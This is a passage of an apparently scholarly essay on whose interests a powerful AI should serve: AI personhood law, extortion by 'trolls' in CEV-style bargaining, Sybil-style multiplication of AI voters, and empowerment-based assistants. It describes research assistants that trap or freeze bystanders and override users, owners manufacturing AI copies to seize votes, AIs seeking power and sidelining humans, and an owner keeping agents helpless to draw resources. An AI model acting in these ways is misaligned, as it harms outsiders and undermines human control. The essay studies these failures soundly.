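Some legislators would rather settle the matter by statute. House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare all AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the bill would also bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. Claggett says the law must draw a clear line between person and program, Fox News reports. A committee heard him and two other supporters in October and November 2025. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469*.

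The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would stop the company's copies from gaining legal rights in Ohio, and its ban on AI leading a business would close one way around that. But it would do so by declaring as fact a claim about minds that no later discovery could correct. It defines AI to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". That might well cover a woman who had moved her mind into a computer, and she would then lose her property and perhaps her marriage. The bill would also bind courts and officials rather than AI designers, so it wouldn't change whom an AI served if its designers had already built in a different rule.

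### Threatening everyone else

A genuine member who is counted only once can still extort the others. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's entry on coherent extrapolated volition about an objection by Thomas Cederborg. The objection concerns Nick Bostrom's proposal for resolving disagreements between moral theories, which Arbital had suggested as a model for combining people's wishes. Delegates bargain as in a parliament, and can use most of their influence on whatever matters most to them. A few people who cared deeply about animals could then prevent cruelty that hardly anyone else would miss. But bargainers need to know what happens if they don't agree, and in Bostrom's original version each has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

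Suppose 1 per cent of the members, whom Yudkowsky calls trolls, really want to create Hell for everyone but themselves. An ordinary member values Heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and Hell at –100. If the talks fail, she has a 99 per cent chance of getting a dictator who creates Heaven and a 1 per cent chance of getting a troll, so her expected value is 0.99 – 1 = –0.01. Since that is worse than nothing, she would accept a deal that gave her nothing. The trolls can therefore demand all resources for their own purposes and offer only to leave everyone else alone. They would gain too if they preferred this deal to a 1 per cent chance of creating Hell.

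More generally, suppose trolls are a fraction p of the members and Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good. If talks fail, an ordinary member can expect a value of (1 – p) – ph, where Heaven is worth 1. If the value of a deal to her is proportional to the resources she gets, the trolls can demand the rest, which is p(1 + h) of the total.

| Trolls among the members | How many times worse Hell is than Heaven is good | What an ordinary member expects if talks fail | What the trolls can demand |
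|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | –0.01 | Everything |

Nobody knows how many humans sincerely want Hell for everyone else, but a rule to serve all agents would also count any mind that someone built. In the town of 20,000, with Hell 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, 200 trolls would be enough to demand everything. Arbital specifies that the trolls' preference is genuine and not a bargaining tactic. An AI that understood people's real wishes would see through an ordinary extortionist's bluff, but an owner who can shape his agents' desires doesn't need them to bluff. He can build 200 agents that really want Hell and want his company to prosper almost as much.

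Yudkowsky accepts the objection as more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from random dictatorship. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw seems fixable, since the trolls would have nothing to threaten if the bargaining started from an arrangement where everybody had an equal share and nobody could harm anyone else. But random dictatorship looks fair at first, and other arrangements that look fair may also have unnoticed flaws.

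A being might exploit other members' compassion instead of their fear. In an online discussion of Moret's proposal to include every being that can feel, a critic asked what would happen if a being claimed it would suffer greatly unless people killed themselves. Moret's version counts only beings that exist at the time, so the AI would have no special reason to create such a being. The critic replied that the AI would still side with one that arose some other way or arrived from space.

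Anyone can make that claim, and it might even be true, but if Suleyman is right about how hard such claims are to refute, nobody could prove it false. An AI that promoted external empowerment would be harder for the monster to exploit, because the AI wouldn't measure the monster's suffering, and killing people takes away all their options. But if the AI favoured whoever has least power, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does, an owner might be tempted to keep his agents helpless so that the AI would send them resources, which he could then take.

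### Counting owners or lineages

The town could easily stop the company by counting owners instead of agents, which would give the company one vote against 20,000. But under this rule, AIs would count only as property, so the rule would replace the group of all agents with a much narrower group of owners. If the town made an exception for AIs that own themselves, the company could train its copies to want the sale and then set them free.

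Counting lineages would keep AIs among the agents being served. Agents that descend from the same original program would share one vote, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for a person who copies herself. This works well for 30,000 copies that the company started this morning, but less well for two copies that have spent ten years apart, one running a hospital and the other a bank, since they may now disagree about nearly everything. Identical twins each get their own vote, even though they come from a single egg.

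Someone would therefore have to decide how different two copies must be before they count separately. The company could give each copy a slightly different personality and ask for 30,000 votes, while its rivals would insist the differences were trivial. Counting lineages doesn't exclude any kind of being, but it adds a vague boundary and gives everyone a motive to argue about it.

### Verifying persons

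Douceur's solution to identities that are easy to create is a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that this is the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks, but finds that in practice someone has to check each applicant by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority also has to detect and cancel lost and stolen identities.

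Checking in person works for humans because each of us has one body, and nobody can make 30,000 adults overnight. A digital agent has no body. If the town registers only those who appear in person, the group is "all humans" again, which at least has a clear boundary. The town could instead tie each AI's identity to a particular computer. Douceur describes a similar system that binds machines to cryptographic keys in their hardware. Each vote would then cost as much as a computer, but a rich company could buy 30,000 computers, and an AI that couldn't afford its own would be left out.

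Whoever ran the register would hold the same kind of power as the committee that controlled the reservoir. When new members are easy to create, somebody has to check every newcomer, even under a broad membership rule, which was supposed to leave such a committee little to do.

### Capping each source

If the town capped each source's influence, it would not have to decide what kind of being a voter is. If no owner's agents could cast more than 1 per cent of all votes, the company would have about 200 votes whether it ran 30,000 copies or 30 million. But if it set up 99 equally large subsidiaries, each holding roughly 1 per cent, it could still have most of the votes. This is a Sybil attack with companies instead of computers, and the town would need to find out who really owned them.

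The cap also treats AIs differently according to who made them. If one laboratory built a million AIs that grew into different individuals, they would share 1 per cent of the votes, while a single AI from a small laboratory could have a full vote. Each of the million would still belong to the circle but would have almost no say in it.

A cap would not stop extortion either. In a town of 20,000, 200 trolls have very few votes, but there are exactly enough of them to demand everything if the bargaining starts from random dictatorship. People would need a separate rule to protect them against threats, because a cap only protects them against being outvoted.

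### Protection before influence

The remaining remedy is to protect every possible member from harm, but to be much more careful about giving them votes and other power over the rest. Schwitzgebel describes something like this in *Debatable AI Persons* as "patchy rights". An AI that might be a person could have full rights to speak, to travel and to be safe from assault and murder, but no right to vote or reproduce. He thinks withholding those two rights would be easier to defend, because AIs that could reproduce easily and vote could have huge political effects. Property rights are harder to settle, because an AI with no property would depend entirely on others and might end up as a slave, while unlimited wealth could give it enormous power. He suggests a generous upper limit on its wealth.

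This means there is far less to gain from faking or manufacturing members. Thirty thousand copies would be protected from torture, but they couldn't outvote a town. The being that demands other people's deaths could require them not to attack it, but nothing more. The trolls would have no threat to bargain with, since no bargain could start from a position in which they were free to harm anyone.

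The protection has to be fairly limited, though. If it included a right to keep running, and each copy cost $10 a month to run, the company could leave 30,000 copies on the town's computers and the town would have to pay $300,000 a month. Anyone who can make copies would have a claim on everyone else's money. Protection from torture doesn't create this problem, because it costs others almost nothing. A being's maker could be responsible for the cost of running it, just as a bond would cover a new member's guaranteed minimum.

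This remedy narrows the circle least, because a being of doubtful status can get basic protection without passing a strict test. But the strict test now comes when members gain influence, and whoever decides who may vote will have the usual reasons to decide selfishly. Schwitzgebel admits that if the AIs were in fact persons, patchy rights would make them second-class citizens in a highly oppressive system, and he would still prefer not to create such AIs unless it was truly necessary.

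Humans should also consider that if AIs came to control the vote, they could use the same arrangement to protect humans from violence while giving them no say in anything. The AIs could even give the reason people now give for withholding votes from AIs, that it would be too risky to share power with beings whose aims they didn't trust.

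## How much universal empowerment asks, and what happens when agents conflict

Refraining from violence requires little of a powerful AI. Empowering every agent requires far more, because the AI has to provide help, and helping one agent can hurt another. Researchers have found it hard to build an assistant that reliably helps even one agent.

### Helpers that got in the way

In the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the helper that kept its leader out of the tunnel to the leader's reward looked only a short way ahead. A helper that looked 12 steps ahead and gave enough weight to the future stood well out of the leader's way. In a grid that small, looking 12 steps ahead is effectively the same as looking ahead forever.

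Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a rival method, which measures the leader's power by the spread of its possible final positions. With that method, the helper left the tunnel clear only when it looked one or two steps ahead, and opened a door for the leader only when it looked two to five steps ahead. Across horizons from 1 to 12 steps, the helper did both only when it looked two steps ahead.

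*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rival method and used it to help people land a simulated spacecraft. A software copilot could change the player's commands but didn't know where the landing site was. It earned rewards for successful landings and for keeping many positions within the craft's reach. In a study of 20 people, a small weight on the second reward raised successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent, mainly because the copilot steadied the craft. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because landing would leave the craft with no other positions within reach.

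A commenter on Cannell's post gave other examples of people who choose to have fewer options, such as tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell answered that the tourists gain a story to tell their friends, so they exchange one kind of power for another. He also thought the landing game was too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years to live after landing, an AI trying to keep her options open would land. That seems right about the pilot, but an AI that only tried to keep people's options open might still untie the protesters.

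These early experiments used small games and simple learning programs, so they show how an objective can go wrong but not how well a current AI system would pursue it.

### The person in the corridor

Homes and hospitals contain people other than the one a robot is there to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this situation in small grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander, the last two played by simple programs. The user and bystander each scored by reaching a goal, and both could stand on the same goal square, so neither had to lose for the other to win. The assistant knew neither person's goal and tried only to increase the user's power.

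In one grid, the user starts in a corner, behind a box. The assistant pushes the box along a narrow corridor, which frees the user and traps the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. But its objective doesn't include the bystander, so it never pulls the box back.

The bystander also lost power when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and when it could move any box without being in the grid itself. In a fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four turns, and it did this more often as training went on, even though nobody had rewarded it for harming her. The results were similar for four measures of the user's power or choice.

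Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the corridor grid, with the same walls and boxes but with the goals and keys in different places. The bystander lost power in 106 of them, and in the other four the goal was in the corridor. The harm depends on a bottleneck that only one person can pass through at a time, and the researchers designed their example grids to have one. Hospitals also have bottlenecks, such as lifts and busy nurses, but nobody has measured how often an assistant would block them.

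A later version of the paper proves when such harm must occur. Suppose an assistant blocks the corridor five more times than a comparison assistant would, and each block reduces the bystander's power by at least 0.3 units. She then loses at least 1.5 units. If everything else the assistant does differently gives her back at most 1 unit, she ends up worse off. This result is mostly arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will face such choices.

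To remedy this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's power, and tested it on the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. Her power rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than before, but the user earned significantly less. The researchers suggest that such an assistant might fit society's values better, but leave open whose interests it should serve. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

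This is the most direct evidence so far that narrow service can harm outsiders, even when nobody wishes them harm and their goals don't conflict with the user's. It gives outsiders a reason to want the robot to serve more agents, but it also gives the user, who may be paying for the robot, a reason to resist. The experiment included only one bystander, while a rule to serve all agents would cover billions.

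### A demand without a limit

Philosophers have argued for decades about how much people owe to strangers. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during a famine in East Bengal, Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer concluded from cases like this that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, however far away the victim is and however many other people could help.

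Each rescue may cost little, but there is always another child to save. If a woman spends 1 per cent of her remaining wealth on each rescue, she has about 37 per cent of her original wealth after 100 rescues and about 5 per cent after 300. Yet the next rescue never looks expensive compared with a child's life. Singer accepted that his principle would require people in rich countries to change their lives drastically, and he also offered a milder version that excuses them from sacrificing anything morally significant.

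A duty to empower every agent could be even more demanding. Singer's duty ends when nothing very bad remains to prevent, but a duty to empower could continue, because even a healthy, rich and well-educated person can gain more power.

Critics of such demanding principles say they leave people no room for lives of their own. Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that a person's deepest projects are what her life is about, and that it is absurd to expect her to drop them whenever doing something else would produce more good. Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that each person may give her own interests extra weight. If she may count them 100 times as much as other people's, she can spend an evening on her garden unless that evening would do others more than 100 times as much good. She would still have to rescue a child drowning in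 a shallow pond, because the child's life matters more than 100 times as much as what she would lose by helping.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that each person has to do only what would be her share if everyone did theirs. If ten people could end a famine by giving $10 each, she owes $10 even if the other nine give nothing. This seems too lenient when two children are drowning and one of the only two adults nearby walks away, since the one who stays would apparently have done her share after saving one child.

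### A machine with nothing else to do

Williams's objection that helping others can require people to give up their own projects doesn't apply to a machine that has none. An AI also wouldn't get tired, so it could spend every hour helping strangers, which would exhaust any human.

But someone has to pay for the AI's work. Suppose a woman rents an AI that can do 100 hours of work a day, and the rent is worth 20 of those hours to her. If the AI spends 99 hours on strangers, she gets one hour of work for rent she values at 20, and her own projects suffer. The demandingness objection then applies to her, and to everyone else whose resources the AI might use, rather than to the AI. Cannell expects even an altruistic AI to begin by seeking power for itself, and an AI with an unlimited duty to help would always have a use for more power.

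The woman may put up with this for a while out of kindness, but she will probably rent a different AI eventually. A universal rule can therefore disappear even if nobody redefines it, because owners stop using machines that follow it. To keep her, the AI would have to leave her more than 20 hours. Even that might not be enough if a rival company offered an AI that gave her all 100, unless the law made every company's AI help strangers to the same extent.

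Singer's principle becomes harder to follow as people abandon it. If ten owners split 100 hours of needed help, each gives 10. If five drop out, the remaining five have to give 20 each, which may persuade more of them to leave. Under Murphy's rule, they would still give 10 each. The arrangement would be more likely to survive, but it would provide only 50 of the 100 hours needed.

### Foxes, bacteria and a turtle

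When agents threaten each other, an AI can't simply help them all. Suppose a fox has 8 bits of empowerment, a rabbit has 6, and the fox kills 50 rabbits a year. An AI that adds up everyone's empowerment would let the fox starve, losing 8 bits to save 300. It could instead feed the fox artificial meat, but the surviving rabbits would breed and run out of grass. The AI would then have to feed them too or limit their numbers, and would end up managing the whole forest. It would treat a human who eats 50 chickens a year much as it treated the fox.

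Infections are a harder case for anyone who wants to serve all agents. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a bacterium that feeds on sugar and has more possible futures where there is more sugar. Such a bacterium might pass some tests of agency. If a patient has 30 bits of power and carries a billion bacteria with 1 bit each, an AI that adds up their power would protect the bacteria from antibiotics. Hardly anyone would accept this. A designer could exclude bacteria or give them very little weight, but that would mean drawing a boundary among agents or ranking them, and a stronger AI could do the same to humans.

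The third case has no conflict at first. A commenter on Cannell's post had no idea how someone would spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and so questioned whether a human-level AI would have a reliable concept of empowerment, since people learn the word from everyday examples of humans helping humans. The commenter suggested that researchers work out a formula and teach it to the AI with many worked examples. Cannell replied that he wanted to build empowerment into the AI's objective, so the AI wouldn't need to learn the concept from examples.

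A formula does give an answer for the turtle, at least for a while. In a tank with 100 squares, the turtle has at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of empowerment. Suppose the AI considers the next 1,000 steps and moves the turtle to an open field. The turtle can now reach about two million squares, which gives it about 21 bits. A larger field would add nothing, because the turtle can't get any further in 1,000 steps. If the AI doubled the turtle's speed, the turtle would gain only about 2 more bits.

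The field would cost only a tiny part of the money. To spend the rest usefully, the AI would have to change the turtle, perhaps by enlarging its brain until it could understand what money is for. Cannell expects that an AI empowering humans might eventually change their minds too, and thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest. It is much less clear that a turtle that understood money would still be the same pet, or that the AI would have helped the original one.

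The same trillion dollars would give $125 to each of eight billion people. An AI that serves all agents therefore needs to know when it has done enough for the turtle, and the formula alone doesn't specify that.

### Three ways to ask for less

A designer could replace the duty to empower everyone with a duty not to disempower anyone, have the AI put those in greatest need first, or give it stronger duties to those nearby. The table applies each rule to the three cases.

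| Case | Duty not to disempower | Priority by need | Stronger duties to those nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and rabbits | Leave them alone | Feed the fox and shelter the rabbits | Help only those on the owner's land |
| Infected patient | Give antibiotics only under an exception for defence | Help the bacteria first, unless the rule excludes them | Unclear, since the bacteria are as near as the patient |
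| Pet turtle | Don't shrink its tank | Provide a decent pond, then stop | Do more for it if it belongs to the owner |

### Not making anyone weaker

The duty not to disempower is usually the least demanding. An AI has to divide its time among those it helps, but it can simultaneously refrain from harming eight trillion beings, so dilution is much less of a problem for this duty. In the corridor, the assistant could have met it by stepping aside, and the user would have lost nothing.

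Restraint sometimes has drawbacks. When Yang and colleagues let the assistant push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much as before. They suggest that limiting an assistant's influence may prevent harm only by preventing help. The duty is also harder to keep when the weak have something the strong want. In the earlier example of the woman whose land an AI could use, the AI would give up at least 30 units by leaving her alone.

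Designers would also have to decide what counts as making someone weaker. If the AI buys the last seat on a train, the next passenger has one fewer option. If it builds a better factory, the workers at the old one may lose their jobs. An AI that had to avoid every such loss could hardly act. But if the rule ignored small losses, humans could lose most of their influence through many steps that were each too small to count.

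We could compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Under this standard, the AI must not lock a bystander in, but it may leave her there if someone else locked her in. This would give humans little help if something other than the AI made them weak. It would still protect the power they had left, and strong AIs might keep such a rule because it would require so little of them.

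The exception for defence leaves room for abuse. A doctor needs it to kill bacteria, which don't intend harm, so it can't be limited to deliberate attackers. An AI that wanted the woman's land could then claim that her farm threatened its water supply. If designers could find judges with no stake in the outcome, those judges could limit such claims.

### Starting with those in greatest need

Priority by need fits the case where humans become the weaker party, because it directs help to whoever has fallen behind. If it sets a level that counts as enough, it also limits what the AI has to do, as a floor does. Without such a level, the AI's work never ends, because somebody always has the least.

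The difficulty is comparing needs across different kinds of beings. If need means having few bits of power, a healthy turtle will get priority over a sick human. Similarly, a thermostat could get priority over a person if Heitzig and Potham's formula covered all agents.

The AI could instead compare each being with a healthy member of its own kind. A turtle with a decent pond would then need nothing, and a woman who couldn't leave her room would need help urgently. This works for turtles and people because nobody chose what a healthy one can do, but an owner can choose what a digital agent is supposed to do. If he designs one to run 10,000 computers and gives it 5,000, he can claim that it is badly disabled.

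Need can also rise faster than people's willingness to meet it. Suppose the woman who rents the AI would accept losing 30 of her 100 hours to people in need. After an earthquake, her neighbours might need 90. Under the rule, she would lose the most hours when she might have the fewest to spare, and she would be most tempted then to redefine "need" or switch to another AI. Capping her loss at 30 hours would make the rule easier to keep, but some people would go without help in the emergencies the rule was meant for.

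### Helping those nearby

Many people think they owe more to their own children and neighbours than to strangers. Singer denied that distance matters in itself, though he accepted that it can be easier to judge how to help someone close by. An AI that owed more to those nearby would serve its owner first, then her household, and distant strangers last. The owner would keep most of her 100 hours and would have little reason to replace the AI.

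An owner might even want her AI to look after the people around her. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who studies assistive robots, says a patient won't use a device regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life much easier (quoted in Yang et al.). An owner can therefore have a selfish reason to want her AI to serve her nurse too, though that reason gets weaker for people she never meets.

This reply gives up much of the robustness that a wide circle was supposed to provide. If a being's weight halves with each step away from the AI, someone ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth as much as the owner. Every agent is still in the circle, but those at its edge get almost no weight. If AIs came to live and work mostly with other AIs, they might regard those AIs as neighbours and humans as distant strangers.

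Nearness could instead depend on how strongly the AI's actions affect someone. The bystander in the corridor would then be very near, because one push of a box can trap her. Humans who relied on an AI for electricity would also be near it, even if it never spoke to them, and more so as their dependence grew. This definition protects the weak much better than one based on physical or social distance. But an AI powerful enough to affect everyone would be near everyone. It would be back to serving the whole world if nearness gave people a claim to its help, but it could still spend most of its time serving its owner if they had only a claim not to be harmed.
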